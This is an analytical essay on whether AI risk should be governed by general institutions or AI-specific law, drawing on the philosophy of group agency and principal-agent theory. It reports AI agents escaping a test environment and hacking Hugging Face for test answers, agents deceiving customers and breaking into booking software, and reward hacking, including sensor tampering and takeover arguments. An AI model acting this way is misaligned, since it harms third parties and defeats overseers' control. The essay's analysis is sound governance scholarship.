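# Whether AI risk should be handled by general institutions or by rules written for AI

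## The claim and the terms it uses

AI governance is the study and practice of guiding how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Some people in the field would rely mainly on laws and institutions that apply to any technology, such as courts that award damages, consumer-protection agencies, auditors, company boards, and the separation of powers within a state. Others want legislatures to write rules specifically for AI, such as requiring developers to report accidents with their most capable systems. California and the European Union already do some of each, so the continuing disagreement is largely about how much to rely on each approach and which dangers general institutions cannot address.

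One argument for relying on general institutions compares advanced AI systems to corporations and states. These are also made by people, outlive and outperform individuals, and can pursue ends that harm the people around them. Over centuries, societies have worked out ways to restrain corporations and states. If advanced AI systems belong in the same class, much of the work of restraining them may already be done.

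### One incident under two kinds of law

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. The agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, they had instructions to hack but none to leave the test or break into another company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the local news site Mission Local. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

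On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general law. He relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair and unlawful practices by any business, and the doctrine of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported that he wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that every major AI laboratory has had the same problem. Very little in the complaint depends on the technology. The California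 Attorney General's Office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accused the company of knowingly developing and testing something dangerous without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and a prosecutor could bring much the same charge against the operator of a chemical plant.

California also has a rule written for AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Developers of the most capable models must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The largest developers must also send the office regular assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Institute for Law & AI,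 which studies AI legislation, thought it far from clear whether SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois covered the breach. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

Both camps can cite this episode. Bonta needed no new statute to sue, and SB 53, which legislators had drafted with AI accidents in mind, did not cover a conspicuous one. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents, which may lead to further action under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime law. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. A reporting duty with a lower threshold would have given officials the basic facts in about two weeks.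 So the failure of SB 53 here is at least as good a reason to widen the rule as to do without it. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed an earlier and broader bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to toughen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

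### The argument in five premises

The argument for general institutions is a composite. Its parts come from different writers, and several of them reject the conclusion.

1. AI systems, corporations and states are all artificial agents: entities that people have made, that hold representations of the world and goals of their own, and that act on them.
2. The main danger of advanced AI is the danger that powerful artificial agents pose in general, which is that their goals diverge from those of the people they affect.
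3. General tools, such as liability, supervision and divided power, have kept that danger tolerable in corporations and states.
4. Those tools would work on AI.
5. Rules written for AI add little.

Conclusion: governments should handle AI risk mainly through general institutions.

The move from premise 3 to premise 4 is an analogy, and it depends on whether AI has the particular features that made each tool work, not just on whether it belongs to the same class. Fines, for example, restrain a company because the company has money and its managers want to keep it. An AI system might count as an artificial agent by every philosophical definition and still have nothing a court could take away. Premise 5 also does not follow from premise 4. For example, negligence law works reasonably well on drivers, but states still require them to pass a driving test.

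One can also argue for general institutions without comparing AI to corporations. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what is needed while governments debate new rules. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim does not require an AI system to be an agent, because product liability already covers ordinary products such as toasters. Refuting the comparison with corporations would therefore leave this argument intact.

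The conclusion has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, general tools are enough, and a legislature that passed no AI-specific rules would lose nothing important. In the weak version, general tools should handle most of the risk, with AI-specific rules for whatever they cannot reach. A single serious danger beyond the reach of general tools would refute the strong version but not the weak one. The weak version is harder to test, because doing so requires measuring how much of the risk each kind of rule handles. The Hugging Face attack is already some evidence against the strong version, since general law gave California's officials a way to sue but no early warning. A defender would have to show that some reporting duty on businesses of every kind could have provided that warning.

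### Principals, agents and alignment

The word "agent" has two meanings in this debate that are easily confused. In philosophy, an agent is anything that acts on its own goals and its own picture of the world. A firm or a state may qualify as a group agent, an organised collective whose beliefs and goals are not reducible to those of any one member. For example, a committee can adopt a policy that none of its members would have chosen alone. In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, as a company's manager does for its shareholders. The software industry probably uses "AI agent" in the economist's sense, and the worry is that such a system may turn out to be an agent in the philosopher's sense as well.

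The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when their goals differ from yours and you cannot see everything they do. Both conditions matter. A builder paid by the day has a reason to work slowly, but a client who could watch every hour would object. A client who can't watch needs a substitute, such as a fixed price, an inspection or a rule that structural work requires a signature. Much of corporate law consists of such substitutes, which is why people who worry about AI are interested in it.

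Alignment means that an AI system or an organisation pursues what the people it should serve want. Those people may disagree. Forkast's *Who is the defendant when an AI agent acts autonomously* describes a May 2026 study from New York University in which AI agents placed in simulated businesses misrepresented product defects, invented company policies and coordinated prices without being told to deceive anyone. The simulations cannot show how often deployed agents do such things. But an agent that hides a defect to make a sale may be aligned with the business, which wants profit, even though it is misaligned with the customers.

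A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The United States had perhaps five to ten such companies in mid-2025.

General tools are laws and institutions that apply regardless of the technology involved. An AI-specific rule is a legal duty that applies only because someone is developing or using AI. A rough test is whether the duty would remain if no AI were involved. By this test, Bonta's unfair-competition claim rests on general law, while SB 53 is AI-specific. Some laws are harder to classify. Axios calls the Take It Down Act the main AI-specific law that Congress has enacted so far, but its ban on publishing intimate images without consent covers ordinary photographs as well as AI-generated ones, so it is mostly a general law prompted by AI. The test also classifies a duty only by who falls under it.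 An inspectorate for frontier developers would therefore be AI-specific even if it copied bank supervision in every detail. Evidence that supervision works in banking supports using the same method for AI, but it doesn't show that existing law is enough.

The two kinds of law can also have different purposes. A damages suit makes someone pay for harm, while SB 53 exists largely to produce information, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. It proposes letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the power to check it. Premise 5 has to be true of this function of law too, not only of punishment and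 compensation.

### Systems, builders and users

Axios reports that a man in Australia wanted a place in a full fitness class and left it to his AI agent to get one. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took the place from someone who had reserved it. A government that wanted to prevent a repeat could govern the AI system, for instance by requiring technical limits on which accounts an agent can reach. It could govern the company that built the model, by requiring it to test the model and making it pay damages if it tests carelessly. Or it could govern the user, who gave the agent the task. People often speak of "regulating AI" without saying which of these they mean, and cloud hosts and firms that customise agents for sale add to the possible targets.

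Fraud shows why the choice matters. Suppose a shop's AI agent lies to customers about a defect, and nobody at the shop told it to. Customers can use existing civil law to try to hold the shop liable. They can invoke apparent authority, the doctrine that a business answers for an agent whom outsiders reasonably believe it has authorised. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's guide, also points to ratification, under which a business that knowingly keeps the benefits of an unauthorised act may count as having authorised it afterwards. A criminal case would be harder to bring because corporate guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains, and here no employee intended anything wrong. An AI-specific rule could fill that gap by penalising the shop for leaving its agent unsupervised, or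 by requiring the model's builder to test for deception before release. Either rule might reduce fraud, but the shop would bear the cost of the first and the builder the cost of the second.

Courts have begun to distinguish the companies that build AI tools from those that use them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, a judge allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which sells AI tools for screening job applicants. The theory was that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its platform. This theory treats the vendor as the agent, so the court did not have to decide how to classify the software itself.

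The five premises shift between these targets. Premises 1 and 2 describe AI systems, while the record in premise 3 comes from organisations. Premise 4 could then mean that liability and supervision will discipline the companies that build and use AI, as they already discipline other companies. It could also mean that something similar will discipline an AI system directly, but the history of companies and states is only an analogy for that. Experience with bank supervision is good evidence about how to supervise OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about how to keep a model inside its test environment.

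### Who holds which part

The comparison between AI and organisations has two prominent proponents. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replaced "AI" with "corporation" in a standard argument that AI will end in catastrophe, and objected that the argument then proves too much. She still thought existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) was a reasonable concern. In the *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), the Cambridge political scientist David Runciman likened states and corporations to robots and said that any disaster with AI would come from losing control of states and corporations. But in his book *The Handover*, in a phrase quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he calls them "both like and unlike AIs". Neither Grace nor Runciman uses the comparison to argue that AI needs no rules of its own.

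Weitzel comes closest to premise 4 in *AI Governance as Corporate Governance*. He argues that corporate theorists have worked on the alignment problem for a century under other names, and that designers of AI systems should adapt their solutions. His proposal is more about AI systems than about companies.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers at the company level, much as American law regulates large financial firms. A firm would fall under these duties because it spends heavily on AI research. The proposal is therefore a rule written for AI and rejects premise 5, although its borrowed design can sound like support for general institutions.

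Desai and Riedl (2026) use the law of agency as a guide to what can go wrong when AI agents act for people, but look to software engineering for part of the remedy. In a client–server design, a program must send a request to another machine to get something done, and that machine can refuse. They argue that such designs address several of the problems covered by agency law in ways arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on human agents. Something would still have to make companies build their software this way, perhaps the threat of an ordinary negligence suit or a statute.

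## Whether AI systems, corporations and states are the same kind of agent

A definition of agency that required flesh or consciousness would sink premise 1 at once. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, works with one that requires neither. Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, counts an entity as an intentional agent if it meets three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
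- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals.
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get some meets all three conditions. A dog also meets them, and a drone or a company might.

Nobody can directly observe whether a company has beliefs, so we need another way to tell. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating an entity as if it had beliefs and goals, and checking whether this makes its behaviour predictable. People and cats pass this test, but volcanoes fail because physics predicts their behaviour better. For Dennett, being an agent just means passing the test. List considers passing good evidence of agency, but holds that an agent must really have beliefs and goals. The difference matters for language models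 because they learn from human writing, which is full of talk about wanting and believing. A model would reproduce this talk whether or not it wanted or believed anything, so its conduct over a long task is better evidence than its descriptions of itself.

### The case for group agents

List argues that there is provisional reason to think some organised collectives really are agents. If so, "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" could describe an intention of Microsoft itself rather than serve as shorthand for the intentions of its managers. List's premises are that nobody can make sense of what certain organised collectives do without treating them as agents, and that if explaining an entity's behaviour requires ascribing a property to it, there is provisional reason to think the entity has that property.

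List supports the first premise with examples from the social sciences. Economists model the firm as a rational actor, and a profit-maximising firm fits the textbook picture of a calculating, self-interested agent better than any human does. Scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. Some collections of people are not agents, such as the pedestrians on a street. Workers on strike are not an agent either, because a strike can be explained by what each worker wants and expects the others to do. An organisation with internal quarrels can still be an agent, as long as observers need to treat it as one to explain what it does.

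List's premise that group agents are indispensable for explaining corporate behaviour seems true of some corporate conduct and doubtful for the rest, depending on the question being asked. Economists treat a firm as one actor when they study prices, but when they study executive pay they separate managers from shareholders and examine the conflict between them. This is a principal–agent problem, which explains the firm's behaviour in terms of individuals.

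The second premise rests on a comparison with physics. Physicists cannot explain the motion of the planets or the behaviour of magnets without gravity and electromagnetic fields, and this is a good reason to believe in both. But a theory can succeed without everything in it being real. Economists often model a whole population as one "representative consumer", though they do not believe such a person exists. List would answer that the representative consumer is a convenience, whereas gravity is not. The dispute is then again about whether group agents are a convenience too, and List has a further argument, from the mathematics of voting, that they are not.

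### How a group can hold a view that most of its members reject

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law says he is liable only if there was a valid contract (call this p) and he broke it (call this q). Each judge reasons impeccably:

| | p | q | p and q | not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
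| Judge 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes |

A court of three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if the contract was valid and he broke it. A majority thinks the contract was valid, a majority thinks he broke it, and a majority thinks he is not liable. If the court adopts the majority view on every question, it contradicts itself, although none of its judges does. Legal scholars found this pattern in real courts' procedures, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma. The court can vote on validity and breach and let those votes determine liability, in which case it finds against the defendant even though two of the three judges think he should win. Or it can vote on liability alone and find him not liable.

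List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can meet three conditions and still guarantee that the group's judgments are complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent, and closed under logic (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). The three conditions are that the procedure works for any combination of rational individual views, gives every member equal weight, and treats every proposition alike, so that the group's verdict on each depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition.

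The table is enough to prove the point for three members. If everyone has equal weight and every proposition gets the same treatment, only the number of supporters can determine whether the court accepts a proposition. If two supporters are enough, the court accepts p, q and "not both", which is a contradiction. If two are not enough, the court does not accept "not both", so by completeness it must accept "p and q", and therefore p. But p also has only two supporters, so the court cannot accept it.

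Real groups therefore give something up. They can give one person authority to settle conflicts, as many companies in effect do with their directors. They can encourage members to converge until the problem goes away. They can require a large majority, but with three questions it must be more than two-thirds to guarantee consistency, and the court in the table would then have no view on any of them. Or they can rank the questions, vote on the premises and accept the conclusion that follows.

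A group that settles some questions first, and lets those answers decide the others, can reach a conclusion that all its members reject. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three worker-owners consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these three claims, so each claim passes by two votes to one, and a group that votes on the claims will make the sacrifice even though none of the workers is in favour of it.

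A group's own record can have the same effect. If a party promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, it cannot simply vote in September on whether to cut other spending, unless it is willing to revise an earlier promise. It has to reason from what it has already said, whatever its members now think about those cuts.

The dilemma is relevant to agency because an observer could not predict the court's ruling from a poll of the judges on liability alone. The observer would also need to know the judges' opinions on the other questions and the court's procedure, since two courts whose judges hold identical opinions could rule in opposite ways if their procedures differ. Something other than any single judge keeps the court's views consistent with one another. If agents are things that form views, keep them in order and act on them, the court at least does what an agent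 does.

This does not show that the court has a mind beyond its judges and rules, and List and Pettit do not think anything mysterious is happening. A sceptic can also object that the example assumes everyone votes honestly. Judge 2 thinks the contract was valid but wants the defendant found not liable. If the court votes on the premises, she can get this result by voting that the contract was invalid. The premise that it was valid, p, then fails by two votes to one, so the court finds no liability. Judge 2's preference is then the best explanation of the ruling, and we don't need to treat the court as a reasoner to explain it. How often this happens is an empirical question. Judges who must publish their reasons have less room to vote this way than politicians trading votes in private, so the degree to which group agency is real probably varies between organisations, and from day to day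 within the same organisation.

### Corporations as artificial intelligence

List also claims that group agents are a special case of AI. He borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for voting systems and other procedures that one can describe as computations carried out by people. Functionalist philosophers hold that something is a belief or a goal because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. If so, agency can run on at least three kinds of hardware: biological in animals, electronic in robots, and social in firms and states. A corporation would then be an AI system whose components are employees, and premise 1 would be close to true by definition.

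List's three conditions for agency cover a very broad class, because many simple machines hold some record of their surroundings and steer towards a target. List suggests that some of the weaker ones are better seen as advanced tools than as autonomous agents, but his conditions include no threshold for separating the two.

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had come to a similar view from robotics. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), he argued that corporations fit the leading AI textbook's definition of an agent, which is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A company keeps its knowledge in databases, in memos and above all in the heads of its staff, and it draws inferences through business processes. Kuipers cites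 Apple's firing of Steve Jobs in 1985 as evidence that a large company is distinct from even its most powerful member. He answers the objection that this was only office politics among managers by saying that companies make decisions through office politics, much as brains do through competition between neurons.

Apple's firing of Jobs shows that the company was distinct from him, but not that it was an agent. A circle of friends can also drop the person who brought them together without becoming an agent. Kuipers is more persuasive on the differences. He thinks corporations are agents but not persons, and doubts that they are conscious. A corporation itself cannot feel guilt or shame, so it has no conscience. Corporations can also split, merge and own one another, which makes it hard to say who did what. Competition between companies gives the survivors a drive to survive, whereas a robot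 has such a drive only if its design includes one. In 2012 Kuipers thought the danger of robots taking over was very small, and he worried about corporations instead.

### Hobbes's artificial man

The political version of the comparison is much older than computers. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by asking why a watch or any other self-moving machine should not count as having artificial life, with a spring for a heart and wheels for joints. He wrote that humans could go further and make the state, "an Artificiall Man; though of greater stature and strength than the Naturall". David Runciman takes this passage as the starting point of *The Handover*. He had tried the comparison out on AI researchers in a 2017 talk called *States, corporations, thinking machines*.

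Runciman reads Hobbes's state as having agency but no intelligence of its own. It makes things happen on a scale no individual could, and it does so as an "artificial person" in the old sense of *persona*, a mask through which someone acts. The historian George Dyson read Hobbes's state as a kind of distributed artificial brain, but Runciman disagrees because Hobbes never credited the state with intelligence. Hobbes had lived through the English Civil War and thought that people were usually more stupid in groups than alone, and he wanted a machine that would work even with a fool on the throne. Runciman does not think the state is literally a robot, because a robot is a thing one can touch. He suggests it is perhaps more like an algorithm, in the way that a recipe is not itself food.

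List requires an agent to have something like beliefs and goals, whereas Runciman requires it to act in the world in its own right. Runciman leaves open whether what lies behind the action is a mind, a will or "simply a big, clunking fist". On his account, things often do one of thinking and acting without the other, as a thermostat does. So the two best-known defenders of the comparison agree that states are artificial agents partly because they mean different things by the term. Premise 1 is about representations and goals, so it needs List's version, and Runciman's account supports it less than his vocabulary suggests.

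Runciman also identifies two differences between AI and both states and corporations. First, states and corporations are made of living people, most of whom join willingly, and have never entirely escaped their human make-up, whereas an AI system has no human parts. Second, a state has more reach and strength than its citizens but is no cleverer than they are, while AI may exceed them in intelligence. That gap in capability affects how risky AI is, rather than whether it is the same kind of agent. Runciman himself fears that the power of states will join with the power of computers in ways that people cannot control.

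Oliver Eagleton attacked both the history and the concepts in Runciman's book in a review for the New Statesman (2023). Runciman holds that modern states and corporations resemble machines because, unlike ancient Rome, they can be copied from place to place. Eagleton replies that feudalism also spread across much of the globe, and that one cannot explain how the British and Bolivian states differ without colonialism, war and revolution, which Runciman's account leaves out. He also complains that the book never properly defines "artificiality" and uses it as if it meant "collective".

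Premise 1 could survive all of this because it doesn't depend on a particular account of how states spread, and List's conditions at least give "agent" a definite meaning. Another of Eagleton's objections is a more serious challenge. He thinks the liberal state was never independent of society but served a particular class, opening markets and securing cheap labour by force. If he is right, the state's goals are those of some of the people in and around it, and it is closer to an instrument than an agent. List would have to show that the state's conduct follows a pattern that this class's interests do not explain, which may be difficult for some states and periods.

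### Made of people, or made by people

List concedes an important difference in a footnote: people constitute group agents, whereas they typically only cause AI systems. A company can't change its mind unless somebody in it changes theirs, or at least does something, but an AI system can change its plan with no corresponding change in any human being. List compares the system's designers to the parents of an adult child, who did much to shape the child but are not the ones acting when the child acts.

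He concludes from this that AI systems are, if anything, more clearly separate agents than corporations are. It took a theorem to show that a group's views do not simply repeat its members' views, but a machine has no members, so no such theorem is needed.

AI systems, corporations and states may be the same kind of agent, but that doesn't settle whether the same methods can restrain them. Pettit calls an organisation "conversable" when outsiders can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back. One of List's referees suggested that organisations may be conversable only because the people in them are, and an AI system would lack that source. List replied in 2021 that engineers could produce the same capacity in another way, though he did not claim that anyone had. Anyone who wants to restrain AI systems with a method used on companies therefore needs to know whether it works on the company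 itself or on the people in it.

### Social technologies

On a rival view, AI systems are comparable to institutions, but neither are agents. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A price compresses scattered knowledge about what people want and what things cost into one number. Government statistics summarise a population in a similar way. A large language model summarises text, and can also rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants who wrote one.

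Farrell and colleagues argue that people treat chatbots as agents for the same reason they treat markets and states as agents: stories with characters are easier to think about than large impersonal systems. In their view, real agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and devise new goals, whereas the models only sample and generate text and images, with no conception of true and false. Shalizi (2025), one of the four co-authors, described the models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

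If they are right, premise 1 is false, but the history of institutions is still just as useful. They point out that societies responded to earlier social technologies with libel law, deposit insurance, election law and financial regulators, and that these came only after sustained effort. Much of that was law written for specific technologies, so it is hard to cite in support of premise 5.

AI companies now sell agents, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes from the language models they are built on. This is an obvious difficulty for Farrell and colleagues' claim, but that claim was about large models. They contrasted these with "more agentive systems" such as some robots, and allowed that future AI might be more like an intelligent agent. In March 2025, they thought all such systems were still very far from human capacities.

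In May 2026 Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi restated the position in *AI as social technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and said that existing AI, like the older institutions, has nothing that could reasonably be called intentionality. They mention agents only in passing. The closest they come to arguing the point is to say that language models are not optimisers, because an optimiser adjusts a model's parameters during training but the finished model does not itself optimise anything. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a chapter for a handbook on the economics of AI, argues the opposite, that AI agents are optimisers and the problem is that we don't know what they optimise.

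This dispute matters less for premise 1 than it appears to, because List's conditions for agency do not include optimising. Human beings are still considered agents even though they mostly settle for what is good enough, as Herbert Simon argued and as Farrell and Shalizi, who build on his work, also stress.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 for the answers to a test look like agents by List's conditions, at least for the length of a task. They could hardly have broken in without keeping some record of where they were and what they had tried. Their conduct makes sense if we describe them as pursuing a goal using information about their surroundings, but not if we describe them as a summary of the world's text. Farrell and colleagues could reply that the agents found a new means to a goal that people had set rather than devising their own, but people also set the purposes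 of most corporations.

So the social-technology view still seems to describe well what a language model is made from. It seems less suited to what a company builds by giving that model tools, a task and hours to work on it, because such a system can carry out a break-in, which a card catalogue cannot do. It remains unclear how many agents there were in the attack. One could count each of the hundreds that took part, the whole group, or the model they shared. Kuipers thought it a serious matter that companies can multiply and merge while people cannot, and copying an AI agent is much easier than registering a company.

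### Agents that nobody can blame

List is largely concerned here with who answers for harm. His main case, which he takes from Pettit, is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy at every level, with terrible safety procedures. After long legal proceedings, the courts had held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. Individuals had each done a little wrong, but the worst of the fault lay in how the company worked, and the law was not treating the company as something that could be at fault.

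Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap. List adapts a definition from Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap exists when three conditions hold: (1) an entity that can act, but that nobody regards as able to bear responsibility, does something harmful; (2) no one else is fully responsible for it; and (3) a human who had done the same thing would have been. The requirement that something acted separates the ferry disaster from a storm at sea, which leaves no responsibility gap because a storm does not act.

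List argues that the people who build and run a company are responsible for what it does only so far as they carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation, and that their shares may not add up to full responsibility. He says the same of AI. The operator, the owner and the manufacturer might all take reasonable care, and a complex system might still do something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. He does not think that unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer. This limit is sensible, because otherwise manufacturers would be least accountable for their least predictable products.

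Blaming the company would have closed the gap in the ferry case, but that alone doesn't justify blaming it, just as having no one else to blame doesn't justify blaming a hurricane. List argues that an entity can bear responsibility only if it can judge its options as right or wrong and respond to that judgement, has the information it needs to do so, and has control over its choices. Being an agent in the sense of premise 1 is not enough, since animals are agents in that sense but don't bear responsibility. List thinks well-organised companies can qualify, because they have ethics committees, compliance departments and procedures for acting on what these decide. Kuipers is more doubtful that an entity without guilt or shame can take responsibility in anything like the human sense.

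List wrote in 2021 that AI systems had goals but were still far from being moral agents. He sees no reason in principle why engineers could not build ones that are. Until they do, he would have regulators keep autonomous systems out of high-stakes work unless a person or company takes full responsibility.

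## Whether being the same kind of agent means posing the same risk

According to premise 2, the main danger of advanced AI is one that powerful artificial agents pose in general, because their goals diverge from those of the people they affect. For this to be true, AI systems must go wrong in the same way as companies and states, and do damage on a similar scale when they do. Being the same kind of agent is not enough. A rowing boat and an oil tanker are both vessels that can run aground, but only the tanker can ruin a coastline. There is good evidence that AI systems go wrong in the same way as companies and states, and the dispute is mostly about scale.

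### How a measurable target takes over

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the agent should do in every situation that could arise, but nobody can write such a contract. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this point to large language models. The equivalent of a complete contract would be a reward function, a formula for scoring the model's behaviour, that correctly scored every possible response to every possible input. There are far too many combinations for developers to write one. So employers and developers both specify only part of what they want, usually a part they can measure.

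Contracts between people work fairly well despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. A decorator who has agreed to paint a hall as quickly as possible does not paint over the light switches, even if nobody mentioned them. He knows what clients normally expect, and a court would probably side with the client if he ignored it. Researchers who applied this account of contracts to AI alignment proposed building AI that could use the surrounding norms to fill gaps in its instructions, as people do. Language models have since learned a great deal about these norms from human writing, so a present-day model would know not to paint over the switches. It is less certain that the model would act on that knowledge if it were scored only on speed.

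A small example shows how much can go wrong. A customer-service department has ten hours of work a day to divide between closing customers' tickets, at ten an hour, and finding out what is wrong with the product. Its manager sees only the number of tickets closed. Multiplying the hours spent on the two tasks and taking the square root gives the value to customers, which is zero if either task gets no time.

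| Hours closing tickets | Hours finding faults | Tickets closed | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 90 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Rewarding the department for closing tickets raises both the number closed and the value of its work up to five hours, so a manager who stopped checking there would think she had found a good target. After that, the count keeps rising while the value falls. The arithmetic is the same whether the department is made up of clerks or AI agents.

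*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a general version of this. People care about several attributes of the world, all of which compete for limited resources, but the agent's score rises with only some of them. If the agent's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible level. The damage then depends on how low that level is. A rule that the department must spend at least two hours a day on faults would have kept the value to customers at 4, even if the manager counted only tickets.

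The theorem is about an agent that maximizes its score, which clerks rarely do because they get bored or feel sorry for a caller. Weak AI systems may also fall short of the maximum because they lack skill. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites experiments from 2022 by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in which more capable agents often earned higher scores while doing worse at what the experimenters wanted. A weak agent might stall at fifty tickets, where the target still looks sound, and a stronger successor might reach a hundred. Testing a target on a current system is therefore a poor guide to how a more capable system will treat it.

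Economists have begun to model AI agents as they model managers. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), a firm's AI agent splits a fixed capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises its score. For example, it might spend computing time on passing performance evaluations without delivering the software the firm needs. The agent also gives some weight to the firm's profit, much like a sales manager who wants the company to survive but also wants his bonus. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further and argues that delegating work to AI agents has the same structure as the principal–agent problem between people. It concludes that better reward signals will not be enough, and that AI developers should borrow from social science.

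### Grace's test case

Grace uses the likeness between AI and companies against the standard case for existential risk from AI. She sets out that case in three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. Such systems are useful, training may produce them by accident, and an agent with partly inconsistent goals may face pressure to become more consistent.
2. Their goals will probably be disastrous for people. Acceptable goals are hard to find and hard to instil, and plenty of harmful goals are useful for a while.
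3. Systems with bad goals will probably take control of the future, either quickly, through some decisive ability, or gradually, by accumulating power and resources.

Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Companies pursue goals because this is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals that society would choose for it. Large companies have far more resources than any individual and seek more. A few details about machine learning do not carry over, but she thinks they are inessential. Step 2 hardly changes, because its example of a goal that is useful at first and ruinous later was already "maximize company revenue". The conclusion is now that corporations will probably cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. She grants that companies cause real problems, but few people think they will end humanity.

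If the argument fails for companies, its three steps are not sufficient as they stand. Grace suggests the conclusion might not apply to companies because they consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, because they are not clever enough, or because their behaviour is not coherent enough. Anyone who believes the argument about AI has to say which of these reasons matters, add it to the argument, and show that AI is different in that respect.

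The history of the East India Company partly supports Grace's view that other organised groups can keep a company's misdeeds under some sort of control. The company, which had its own army, came to rule much of India, so even a company can realistically accumulate power gradually. It lost that power to the stronger British state, which fits her view but also suggests that the control depended on someone stronger being available.

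She also doubts step 2 because a slightly wrong goal may do little harm. People's values differ, and most of us would not call it a catastrophe if somebody else's values shaped the future. Simple mathematics supports her point. Let U be the true value of an outcome and U′ the score an AI system maximises. If U′ is within ε of U for every outcome, the outcome with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because its score is at most ε too high and the best outcome's score is at most ε too low.

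Critics answer that the main worry is large errors in rare situations. For example, people might reward an AI system whenever their sensors show that all is well. This score could be accurate for years, but once the system can tamper with the sensors, a disaster that nobody can see would get the highest score. The bound of 2ε would still hold, but ε would be very large.

An error can also be larger than it looks. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses agents whose score gives a little credit for a mere means to the goal. For example, a charity that builds hospitals might need a hundred months to raise the money for each one. Its score gives 100 points for a finished hospital but, because it is badly designed, also adds 5 points for every month in which the bank account is full. Those 5 points look negligible beside 100, but building one hospital after another earns only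 about one point a month, while keeping the money earns five. A charity that maximises this score therefore fills its account once and never builds anything.

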